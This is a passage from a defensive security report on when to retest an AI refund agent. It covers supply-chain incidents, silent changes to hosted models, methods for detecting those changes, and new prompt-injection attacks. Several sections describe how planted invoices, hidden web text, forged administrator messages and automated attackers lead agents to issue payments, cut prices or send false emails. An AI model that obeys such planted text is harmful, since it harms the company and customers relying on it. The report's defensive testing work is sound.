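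Investigators should search logs for signs of the intruder and for any secrets the intruder may have read there. Markovic reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes included a user's GitHub token in a response, and a gateway that stored full responses would have stored the token too. LiteLLM had disclosed a related fault in March that could copy API keys into spending logs. The company should also replace any credentials it finds in the logs.

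The false-invoice test result probably remains valid if the company rebuilds the gateway from the version it tested, and if its policy documents and instructions to the model still match their recorded hashes. If the company installs a newer version of the gateway instead, it should also test that version with a sample of the old false invoices.

### What a contract can secure

A company's contract can require a supplier to report security incidents by a deadline, in addition to any report the law requires. A clause that covers only "confirmed breaches of customer data" would probably not have required LiteLLM to report the key it exposed in May, because nobody had yet used it to enter the platform. A better clause would also cover suspected incidents and exposed credentials that could give access to a customer's systems or the supplier's release process.

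Even a short deadline may be too long to prevent harm. In October, LiteLLM noticed the malicious release shortly before 13:00, and the attacker was trying stolen credentials by about 16:10. A supplier that took the full 24 hours allowed for notice would have warned its customers about 21 hours after that. With 72 hours, it could have sent the notice after publishing its final account of the attack. LiteLLM posted public updates the same day, so customers who followed them would have learned of the attack sooner than either deadline required.

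The first notice may also contain too little information to act on. According to OpenAI, Mixpanel discovered its breach on 9 November 2025 and told OpenAI that it was investigating, but did not supply the affected records until 25 November. Until then, OpenAI could not tell exactly whose details the attacker had. A contract should therefore set separate deadlines for the first warning and the list of affected records, and require the supplier to correct any earlier statements that prove wrong. It can also require the supplier to keep its logs and answer questions, which would help the company decide what to retest.

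No contract clause can make a supplier report an intrusion it has not noticed. In the LiteLLM incident, the attacker had access for eleven days before the malicious release. Contracts also give little protection against incidents at a supplier's own suppliers. The refund company could require its model provider to pass on notices from those suppliers, but it would have no direct claim on a company like Mixpanel and might not know that the provider used it.

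Many open-source components come with no contract for support or notification. Neely (2026), in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, points out that purchasing checks designed for large suppliers can miss a risk that arrives as a routine package update. Paying for support may bring some protection. LiteLLM's enterprise customers who used its private registry did not receive the October malware, but this was because they got their software from a different place, not because someone warned them. For a free gateway, the refund company has to follow the maintainers' announcements and security researchers' reports itself, and keep its own list of the machines that run the gateway and the keys it would need to replace.

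## Changes a provider makes to a hosted model

The refund company can check its gateway against a hash, but it cannot check its model this way because only the provider has the model's files. The company sends a request containing a model name, and the provider decides which model answers it.

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists what can change in a hosted model while its name stays the same, including the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), the provider's system prompt (standing instructions that come before the customer's), the filters that block misuse, the sampling settings, the serving software and the hardware. Providers change each of these on their own schedule, often without changing the name.

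Some of these changes are unintended. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or a bad update altered the system prompt that xAI's model Grok used on the social network X. It also cites faults in Anthropic's serving systems that year, which degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went unnoticed for weeks.

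A change to the filters can overturn a security result even when the model's weights stay the same. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, attacks on a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts with Anthropic's safeguards off and 0.5% with them on.

### Which system a result describes

In April 2025, people using ChatGPT noticed that its GPT-4o model had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI traced this to a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and reversed it within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so users could not tell which version they had, and researchers who had tested it days earlier did not know whether their findings still applied.

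Ristea and Mavroudis use this case to argue that an evaluation needs a stable reference to the system it tested. In ordinary software, a version number or hash provides one. They call a name stable over a context, such as a period or a group of users, if it always leads to the same configuration within that context.

Suppose a company found in March that a hosted model resisted its false invoices. That result can remain true of the model it tested, but to show that the same model is now answering its customers, the company needs a name that always refers to the same configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis call a security claim "unbound" when nobody can use the model's name to find the configuration the claim describes. If a later tester gets a different result, the first test may have been wrong, the methods may have differed, or the model may have changed.

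The argument is sound, but the GPT-4o case supports only part of it. The people affected were using the model in ChatGPT under a general name, so the case does not show that the dated versions OpenAI sells to developers also changed. The changed model was in service for only four days, so a company that tested its agent during that time would have a result for a model that was no longer in service by the end of the week.

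### What providers offer

Providers sell dated versions, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and describe them as fixed. A customer who chooses one avoids being deliberately moved to a new model, as can happen with a general name like gpt-4o. Choosing a dated version is the best available way to fix the configuration of most hosted models, but the date does not identify the filters or serving software, and the customer cannot verify that the weights have stayed the same.

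OpenAI also returned a code called system_fingerprint with each answer, which was supposed to identify the configuration used. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes across six model names between March and May 2026, using the same prompt and settings throughout. Even the steadiest dated version returned 37 different codes, and the most common one appeared in only 18.8% of its answers. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and has left it out of its newer interface.

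These codes probably overstate how much the models changed, since a different code might only mean a different machine. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 19 OpenAI endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) using the probabilities that some providers return for each possible next word. They found no change on any of them, including gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which returned 129 different codes in the later study. The two studies cover different months, and the earlier one set a high threshold for detecting live changes, so it may have missed small ones. Still, a company that retested whenever the code changed would retest constantly for little reason.

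In January 2026, the hosting company Together AI announced in its changelog that it would redirect requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A customer who missed the announcement would have kept requesting the old model by name and receiving answers from the new one.

Retirement schedules give customers time to test a replacement, but the provider chooses the date. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, stress that providers update and withdraw models on timelines customers don't control, and recommend running regression tests continuously instead of only at release.

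Test results from preview access can also go out of date, because the provider may change the model or its filters before release. Results in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, may not apply to the version a customer uses. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, some results come from Fable, which most customers can buy, and others from Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards for vetted organisations. Anthropic labels each result, so a customer can check which ones apply.

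Two models can also answer requests sent to the same model name on the same day. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8 would answer queries on some sensitive topics instead, which would affect fewer than 5% of sessions on average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes testers whose scores blended the two models' results. In one benchmark, the switch happened partway through a task and appeared only in a separate log entry. Security testers should therefore record which model answered each attack, where the provider reveals it.

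Anthropic changed the safeguards on Fable 5 without changing the model's name. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported a new classifier that blocked one known jailbreak technique (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) in over 99% of cases. Anthropic announced this improvement, but a customer who compared only model names would have missed it.

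### Detecting a change with simple questions

A customer can check for unannounced changes by repeatedly asking a model the same questions and comparing the answers. A single answer proves little because answers vary at random. But if a model asked to pick a colour chooses red 60% of the time one month and 40% the next, something has probably changed.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, turned this idea into a statistical test. They designed it to catch resellers that charge for one model and serve a cheaper one. The refund company could use the same calculation to compare a model with its own past:

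1. Choose five questions with a short list of possible answers, such as letters, numbers or colours.
2. On the day of the security test, ask each question 1,000 times with fixed settings. Count each answer, with unusable replies as their own category. These 5,000 answers are the reference.
3. Later, ask each question 50 times with the same settings, which takes 250 requests.
4. For each question, combine the old and new answers to calculate the counts to expect if nothing had changed. Then add up (observed − expected)² ÷ expected over every answer in both sets. This is Pearson's chi-squared statistic. It gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the model is the same.
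5. Combine the five p-values into one, using the Cauchy combination test, and report a change if the result is 0.05 or less.

Suppose the model originally chose red 600 times, blue 300 times and green 100 times. In the later check, it chooses red 20 times, blue 20 times and green 10 times. If nothing had changed, the expected counts for the later check would be about 29.5, 15.2 and 5.2. The chi-squared statistic is 9.33, and the p-value is 0.009.

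The last step converts each p-value to tan[π(0.5 − p)] and averages the five results to get T. The combined p-value is 0.5 − arctan(T)/π. A small p-value becomes a large number, so one revealing question can outweigh several uninformative ones. If the other four questions each gave a p-value of 0.5, the combined value would be 0.047, just low enough to report a change.

Miao and colleagues tested the method on 16 models by secretly replacing each one with each of the others. For the four models they studied in most detail, the method was correct more than 99.5% of the time with 250 requests. Each check cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents.

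That success rate is a poor measure of false alarms because it averages 15 cases in which someone had swapped the model and only one in which nobody had. A test with an 8% false alarm rate could still score 99.5%. The method is designed to have a 5% false alarm rate, which would give a company that checked daily about 18 false alarms a year. The company could repeat the check after each alarm and act only if the second check also raised one. If the two checks were independent, that would leave about one false alarm a year.

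### What the simple questions miss

A provider's update may be a much smaller change than swapping one model for another. Miao and colleagues also kept the model the same and changed its settings in 26 ways, from adding a neutral system prompt to making it prefer the first option in a list. Some minor changes set off frequent alarms, but for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek Flash, some changes the researchers classed as large never set off any. A company that gets no alarm therefore cannot conclude that nothing has changed.

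A bigger limitation for security is that the questions are harmless. A request to pick a colour probably wouldn't trigger a new filter that acts only on suspected attacks, or Fable 5's switch to Opus 4.8, which depended on the topic. The refund company should therefore send a few of its stored false invoices along with the simple questions. This small sample could reveal a large drop in resistance, but comparing attack success rates reliably takes more attempts.

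The company should send the questions from the same account and region as the live agent, because providers sometimes try a new configuration on some customers first. It should leave out its own instructions to the model, because an edit to them could set off the alarm. *You've Changed* (2025), an earlier study of the same task, notes that a gradual rollout can also begin while the company is collecting answers. The sample would then mix answers from two models, and the difference between the models would look smaller than it was.

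### More sensitive methods

The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* can detect smaller updates. When temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is at its lowest, a model usually begins its answer to a given prompt with the same word every time. For some prompts, two words are almost exactly tied for first place, so the opening word varies. Even a slight change to the weights can break the tie, after which the model always chooses the same word. The researchers find such prompts by trial and error, then send them repeatedly to check for this change.

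With five prompts and three answers to each, the method would rank a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one 90% of the time. The figure was 87% even when the only change was a single step of further training. The researchers then monitored 53 live endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight, including the one that Together AI had announced. The endpoints mostly served inexpensive models, so the share may be different for the models that large companies use. The method fails where the provider hides the start of the model's output.

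Changes seem to be fairly common. In the 2025 study of next-word probabilities, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two said they could not share details, so a customer who detects a change may never learn what it was.

Many detected changes will have nothing to do with security. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, built a monitor that sends 800 short requests at a time. In controlled trials, it detected a switch to a new model version, new serving software or a compressed copy of the model at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a small change in the temperature setting. When it reported a change at Parasail, a hosting company, Parasail confirmed that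 it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed. At another host, the monitor reported a change at nearly every check.

The refund company should therefore respond to an alarm with a short attack test before a full retest. If the provider cannot explain the change and more attacks succeed in the short test, the company should treat the change as a major model update, which invalidates its false-invoice result under R-BED. If the short test shows no difference, a person can decide whether the old result is good enough to use until the next full test.

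None of these methods can prove that a model is unchanged. A dishonest provider could recognise the test questions and send them to the old model. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some questions secret and changing them regularly. A stronger solution would be for the provider to run the model on hardware that signs each answer along with a record of the exact configuration. This would need the provider's cooperation and equipment that does not yet exist at the scale needed.

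### Attack resistance from one version to the next

Newer models often resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for its successor, Opus 5. Anthropic also tested its own software in 129 browser scenarios that it chose, and no attack succeeded against Opus 5.

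*INFUSE* (2026), an independent benchmark of indirect prompt injection, also shows progress within one model family, from 26.3% for GPT-5 to 12.6% for GPT-5.4. But the smaller, less capable GPT-5-Nano did better than both, at 8.4%. This fits Dziemian and colleagues' finding that resistance depends more on a model's family and training than on its general ability.

Some newer versions of a model resist attacks less well than the versions they replace. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) measured how often persuasion and automated search got harmful answers from a model. The success rate fell from 5.76% for Opus 4.8 to 2.72% for Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% for Fable 5.1. Between the two Fable versions, the success rate of a single persuasive message rose from 0.42% to 7.63%, although one kind of search attack on child safety became less than half as successful.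 These attacks come from the user and are not prompt injection, so the figures do not predict how Fable 5.1 would treat a false invoice. They do show that a release with a small change in version number can undo an earlier improvement.

| Earlier model | Later model | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Prompt injection, up to 15 attempts | 5.5% to 2.0% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 | Indirect prompt injection | 26.3% to 12.6% |
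| Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Persuasion and search for harmful answers | 2.72% to 8.19% |

A model can also improve on a benchmark while becoming worse in a way that matters to a particular customer. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is its most resistant model so far on an external prompt injection benchmark, but that it is somewhat more likely than the earlier Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it cannot verify. This could affect the refund agent when a customer writes that a manager has already approved the refund.

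A low success rate can have other explanations. Fable 5 did well in the red-team study partly because it refused to engage, and a refund agent that refuses too often will turn away honest customers. In *INFUSE*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 3.2% because a spending limit cut its test runs short. When the refund company compares two versions, it should also count how many ordinary refunds each one completes correctly.

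### Staying on a fixed version or moving early

Using a fixed version of a model gives the company time to test a replacement before customers use it. Old test results also stay valid longer, because the provider is less likely to change the weights. But attackers keep learning while the model stays the same, and the company misses any improvements in the next version. In the Gray Swan test, attacks succeeded nearly three times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 5.

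Switching to a new model on the day of release can be just as harmful. In the red-team study, attack success rates tripled from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, and a company that switched at once would have accepted that increase without knowing. Nobody has measured whether switching at once or waiting leads to fewer successful attacks on real companies, and the published results are mixed.

For an agent that can pay out money, it is safer to stay on a dated version and start testing each new version as soon as it is available. The company should run its false invoices and some ordinary refund requests on both versions, and switch if the new one does at least as well. It should also set a deadline for deciding, because delays in testing can otherwise keep a weak model in use until the provider retires it. An agent that only answers questions about the returns policy can do less damage, so the company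 could reasonably use the general name for it and accept updates as they come.

Companies have to test new versions of a hosted model quickly because the next version may arrive within months. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 on 9 November. A company that took three months to approve each version would have approved Fable 5.1 after Fable 5.2 came out. A company can skip a version that offers no security benefit, but it should leave enough time before its current version is retired to test at least two replacements, in case the first fails.

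## New attack methods and more capable attackers

Even if every component of the refund agent still matches its pins, criminals may find a better way to deceive it or get better tools for breaking in. The company can learn about these changes through threat intelligence, which is information about attackers, their methods and the weaknesses they exploit.

### What counts as a new attack

This trigger is the hardest to define because no version number changes. A program can match a vulnerability notice to an inventory, but a report of a new attack method usually describes how somebody fooled one agent, and a person has to work out whether the method would fool another. The publication date doesn't show when the danger began, since attackers may have used the method for months before anyone wrote about it.

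Even "new" is hard to define, because an attacker can reword one planted instruction in thousands of ways. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large set of red-team attacks may contain many repeats of the same attack. The refund company would never stop testing if it treated every rewording as new. But it might never retest if it waited for a new category of attack, because "prompt injection" already covers almost any text that an attacker could plant.

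Testers can count an attack as new if it reaches the model by a route they did not try, gives the model a different reason to comply, or causes a different harm. Under this rule, an invoice that cites a false refund policy and one that claims a manager's approval are two attacks. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that the justification affects how often an attack succeeds.

### Why resistance to old attacks predicts little

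A company whose agent has resisted every stored attack might reasonably hope that it will resist the next one too. Several experiments suggest otherwise.

In January 2025, NIST published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes tests by the group now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The testers used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces in which an agent doing an ordinary task comes across planted instructions. The agent ran on an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. AgentDojo's strongest standard attack succeeded 11% of the time. A red team from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to write new attacks for this model, and tried them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks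 also worked in the simulated travel, banking and messaging settings, though they weren't designed for them.

That was one model, which newer ones have long since replaced. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They adapted their attacks to each defence, in some cases using software to propose an attack, score the result and try again. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand. Success rates rose above 90% for most of the defences.

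One defence, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after any outside text so that the model still follows it. This did not protect against the new attacks, because they presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user had asked.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power. They also gave their software confidence scores from some of the detectors, which a dishonest customer of the refund company could not get. Their figures therefore show what a determined attacker could achieve, but give little indication of how often ordinary attacks succeed.

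In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini models with 1,799 stored prompts containing attacks. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist injections. The researchers then used three automated methods to develop new attacks against Gemini 2.5 on two tasks. Success rates ranged from 0% to 94.6%, and the researchers acknowledge that without these tests they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

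| System tested | Stored or standard attacks | New attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet (CAISI) | 11% | 81% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (Nasr and colleagues) | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign, a model trained on examples of attacks (Nasr and colleagues) | 2% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 (Shi and colleagues) | 18% | 0% to 94.6% |
| GPT-5.6 (Wallace and colleagues) | 0% | Below 4% |

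The last row has the most encouraging result. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a model, also called GPT-Red, to write prompt injections while other models trained to resist them. The model successfully attacked every earlier OpenAI model it faced, up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, which resisted every human-written attack in a set from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. GPT-Red's new attacks on GPT-5.6 in the same scenarios succeeded less than 4% of the time.

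So a model with a low score on old attacks can also have a low score on new ones, at least when the developer has trained it against a strong attacker that keeps adapting. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from the same attacker that later tested it, and someone with different ideas might do better. On harder sets of attacks that OpenAI kept out of training, including GPT-Red's strongest, the model's average resistance was between just over 50% and 89%. The refund company cannot assume that its own agent belongs in the last row of the table unless somebody has attacked it with new methods.

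Stored attacks are still worth keeping. Shi and colleagues tested eight defences with three attack methods each, and the old attacks did better than the adapted ones in eight of the 24 comparisons. The adapted attacks did at least as well in the other 16. A team that ran only the adapted attacks would have underestimated how vulnerable the defences were in those eight cases.

### From a threat report to a test

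In July 2026, Mascellino reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. The refund agent does not browse the web and cannot send cryptocurrency, so an engineer skimming the headline would probably discard the report.

To decide properly, the engineer should work out the attack's precondition, meaning what must be true of a system for the attack to work. This attack needs an agent that can move money and that reads text an outsider can write, including text a person would not see. The websites and cryptocurrency in this case are incidental. The refund agent can issue refunds and reads files that customers upload, so it may well meet the precondition.

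The company should next check whether hidden text in an uploaded file reaches the model. The software that converts the file to plain text might remove the hidden text. If so, the agent is safe from this attack for now, but only because of that software, so the company should add it to the result's list of dependencies.

If the hidden text gets through, a tester can write a harmless local version of the attack. The tester sets up a copy of the agent with invented customers and a dummy payment service that records requests but pays nothing. The test invoice contains an ordinary claim for a $40 kettle and a hidden line stating that the customer is owed more. An identical invoice without the hidden line shows whether the agent would have made the same mistake anyway. The attack succeeds if the dummy service receives a request for a refund that the policy does not allow.

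One attempt at each attack isn't enough. When CAISI repeated five attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. With a 57% chance of success on every try, practically every attack would have worked at least once in 25 tries. Some must therefore have kept failing, so the company should record a result for each attack as well as the average.

If the agent resists the invoice, the tester should spend perhaps a day varying the hidden text's wording, position and stated reason. Copying the published attack exactly would only show that the agent resists an attack that its model's provider may also have read about. The tester then adds the versions that worked, and a few that nearly did, to the regression suite, the stored set of attacks that the company reruns later. Each entry should include the source, the date, the precondition and the harm. Access to the suite should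 be limited because the attacks in it could be used to steal from the company.

### Where reports come from

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems. It gives each technique an identifier and includes case studies, much like the older ATT&CK catalogue for ordinary hacking. The refund company can label its stored attacks with these identifiers and look for relevant techniques it has never tested. OWASP publishes lists of the most important risks for applications built on language models, and prompt injection comes first in the 2025 edition. These lists are good for planning a first test but are poor triggers for repeating it, because their categories are too broad to change when a new kind of false invoice appears.

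Companies in the same industry also warn each other through incident-sharing groups, often in confidence. A warning from another retailer whose agent has just paid a false claim is more useful than almost any published report, because the two agents probably work in similar ways. This kind of sharing was still immature for AI in June 2025, when Schmidt Sciences' *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* listed it as something the research community needed to foster.

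Bug bounties pay outsiders to report weaknesses. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues described has become a regular event, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. AI developers have also sponsored a three-week public bounty for prompt injections against agent software in real use. The refund company could get evidence about its own system by offering a small bounty on a test copy of its agent. It would have to sort through many near-identical submissions, and should pay for new methods, not new wordings of old ones.

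Public collections of attacks can make a model look more secure than it is. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 of the successful attacks from their competition, all against the open model Qwen. They chose attacks that had failed to transfer to any closed model, and gave the more dangerous material to the developers and to government institutes. This was responsible, but a company that runs the public set against a closed commercial model should expect few successes, even if the model is vulnerable to other attacks.

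CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that, in the same competition, attacks that beat the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but attacks on weaker models did not carry over to more resistant ones. An attack reported to have fooled one of the most resistant models is therefore worth testing promptly, even if the refund company uses a different model.

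### Most reports do not need a test

A security manager might object that most threat reports are irrelevant or are advertisements, and that responding to them all would waste testers' time. There is good evidence for the first complaint. Google searched a public archive of web pages for prompt injections and reports that most of what it first found was harmless, including many research papers, educational posts and security articles about prompt injection. According to SecurityWeek, the real injections included pranks, search engine tricks, attempts to keep AI agents away and some malicious attacks. Google also describes pages that tell an agent to delete all the files on the user's machine, but considers this simple attack unlikely to work, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*.

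The complaint that these reports are advertising is also fair, since many come from vendors that sell protection against the attacks they describe. But an attack may still work, and a tester can often check whether it does in an afternoon. The company should ignore the vendor's estimate of its severity and look only for a method it can try.

Four questions remove most reports before they reach a tester:

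1. Does the report explain what the attacker controlled and what the agent then did?
2. Does our system meet the precondition, stated as generally as possible?
3. Could the attack cause a harm that we care about?
4. Have we already tested the same route, reason and harm?

A report that fails the first question goes no further unless someone can get the details. The next two decide whether it matters to this company, and the last prevents duplicate tests. The company can apply them to four attacks from 2026:

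| Attack | Precondition | Does the refund agent meet it? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text that asks for a payment | The agent reads outsiders' text and can move money | Yes, if hidden text in uploads reaches the model | Write a test |
| Text that tells an agent to delete files | The agent can run commands on a computer | No | Record the report |
| Hidden text that an agent stores and later treats as fact | The agent reuses outsiders' text in later tasks | Perhaps | Check the document store |
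| A message with forged details showing that it came from an administrator | The agent trusts such details and can change prices or orders | Perhaps, if customers can imitate staff messages | Write a test |

The security company Forcepoint reported the stored-fact attack, and TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes how the false fact can resurface in unrelated tasks weeks later. The attack may still apply to the refund agent even if the agent keeps no memory between conversations, because its document store keeps the files that customers upload. If a search on behalf of one customer can return another customer's file, the store works as a memory and the agent meets the attack's precondition.

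The forged message is one of GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI let GPT-Red practise on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attack the real agent. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an item to $0.50, order a new product and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. A refund agent that believes a customer's claim to be a manager could fail in much the same way.

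Grouping reports by precondition also reduces the work when several arrive together. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four ways within ten days, all by exploiting the same flaw. The refund company could plan one round of testing around that flaw instead of four separate rounds.

The filter will sometimes reject a report that matters, most often because someone described the precondition too narrowly. Scheduled tests, in which people attack the agent without a script, give the company another chance to find what it missed.

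### How laboratories keep testing

OpenAI and Google now look for new attacks themselves instead of waiting for outside reports. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the process for Atlas, a browser whose built-in agent can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a model to attack the agent by writing a prompt injection and sending it to a simulator, which returns a record of the agent's simulated reasoning and actions. The model uses this record to improve the injection, and repeats the process several times. This gives it an advantage over outside attackers, who cannot see the agent's reasoning.

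In one test, the attacking model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead.

OpenAI uses the successful attacks to train a new version of the agent and to improve its monitoring, its instructions to the model and other safeguards. When it sees criminals using a technique, it can imitate that technique in the same process. In December 2025, OpenAI released a security update because its attacking model had found a new class of injections. OpenAI gave no attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much it helped.

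Google runs its adaptive attacks continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Testing old versions alongside new ones helps show whether an attack succeeded because the attack improved or because the model got weaker. If a new attack also works on last year's version, the weakness existed before the new version.

Shi and colleagues also show that a fix need not involve changing the model. Adding a warning after the outside text, telling the model not to reveal private information, cut the attack's success rate against Gemini 2.5 from 94.6% to 6.2%. They suspect the warning suits their simple test and may work less well against more complicated attacks.

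OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection, and Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

The refund company cannot train its own attacking model, but it can copy the basic process on a small scale. A tester could spend one day a month using an ordinary language model to attack a copy of the agent. The company knows its agent's instructions and policies and can read its logs, so its testers start with more information than a criminal has. The work doesn't have to be expensive. In Google's tests of Gemini 2.0 Flash with no defences, developing a highly successful attack cost less than $10. The company shouldn't leave this testing to the model's provider, which doesn't know the company's refund policy.

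### A jump in attackers' tools

Attackers can also become more dangerous without a new method, if a new tool lets them do quickly what used to take an expert weeks. Retesting needs a separate trigger for such tools, because no report will describe a new attack for testers to reproduce.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their own software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes it as Anthropic's most capable model for cyber work at that point. Some people suspected the announcement was marketing. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that it was unclear what part humans had played. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model, and its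 *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and treated two skills separately. One is exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure this skill, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

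The gain in discovery, which means finding previously unknown flaws, was unclear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious published flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

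Which results to question depends on whether attackers have become better at finding flaws or at exploiting them. Suppose the refund company's testers once found a flaw that could crash the gateway, but failed in five days to use it to take control of the machine. The company accepted the risk because an attack seemed too difficult. If attackers become better at exploiting flaws, that decision is less sound, even if nobody has found a new flaw. The company should reopen every weakness that it left unfixed for this reason. It should also look for small weaknesses that might work in combination, because two companies with access to Mythos Preview, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, noted that it could chain minor bugs into serious attacks. If attackers become better at finding flaws, the company should search its own code with the strongest tool it can get.

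A penetration test report has to state how long the testers had, how skilled they were and which AI tools they used. Otherwise nobody can judge whether a new tool would make attackers more capable than those testers.

The restricted release gave companies some time, because criminals could not simply buy access. An announcement of this kind should therefore lead to a review, followed by a retest when attackers are likely to have something similar. Epoch AI's estimate suggests that, if progress continued on the earlier trend, leading models in general would reach the level of Mythos Preview around November 2026, with a confidence interval from July 2026 to May 2027. A company that last ran a break-in test before April 2026 should now consider the result doubtful.

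Tools for deceiving agents are improving as well. In Nasr and colleagues' 2025 comparison, people working together succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in only 69%. By July 2026, GPT-Red was finding more successful attacks than human red-teamers had in the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, though Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still devise kinds of attack that it does not find. OpenAI built GPT-Red for its own use, but Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing their own tools to target AI agents. If human testers created all of the refund company's false invoices, the company should repeat that test with an automated attacker.

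Better tools for deceiving the model do not weaken the refund-limit result, because the payment service applies its check whatever the model writes.

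## Changes to tools, permissions and data sources

An agent can do harm only through its tools and permissions, and planted text can mislead it only if it reads that text. Other people can change what the agent can do and what it reads without touching the model or the agent's code. For instance, a supplier might rewrite a tool's description, or a manager might open the document store to outsiders. Neither change would appear in a vulnerability database.

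### Tool servers that other people run

Suppose the refund company wants its agent to check whether a kettle arrived before paying a claim. A courier offers a parcel-tracking tool on its own server. The agent connects to that server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the tool-server standard Anthropic introduced in late 2024.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes how the agent's software, called the client, requests a list of tools from the server. For each tool, the server returns a definition with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that lists the parameters. The definition may also include annotations, which are hints about the tool's behaviour, such as whether it only reads data. The client normally passes the descriptions to the company's model, so the courier writes part of the model's input and can change it at any time.

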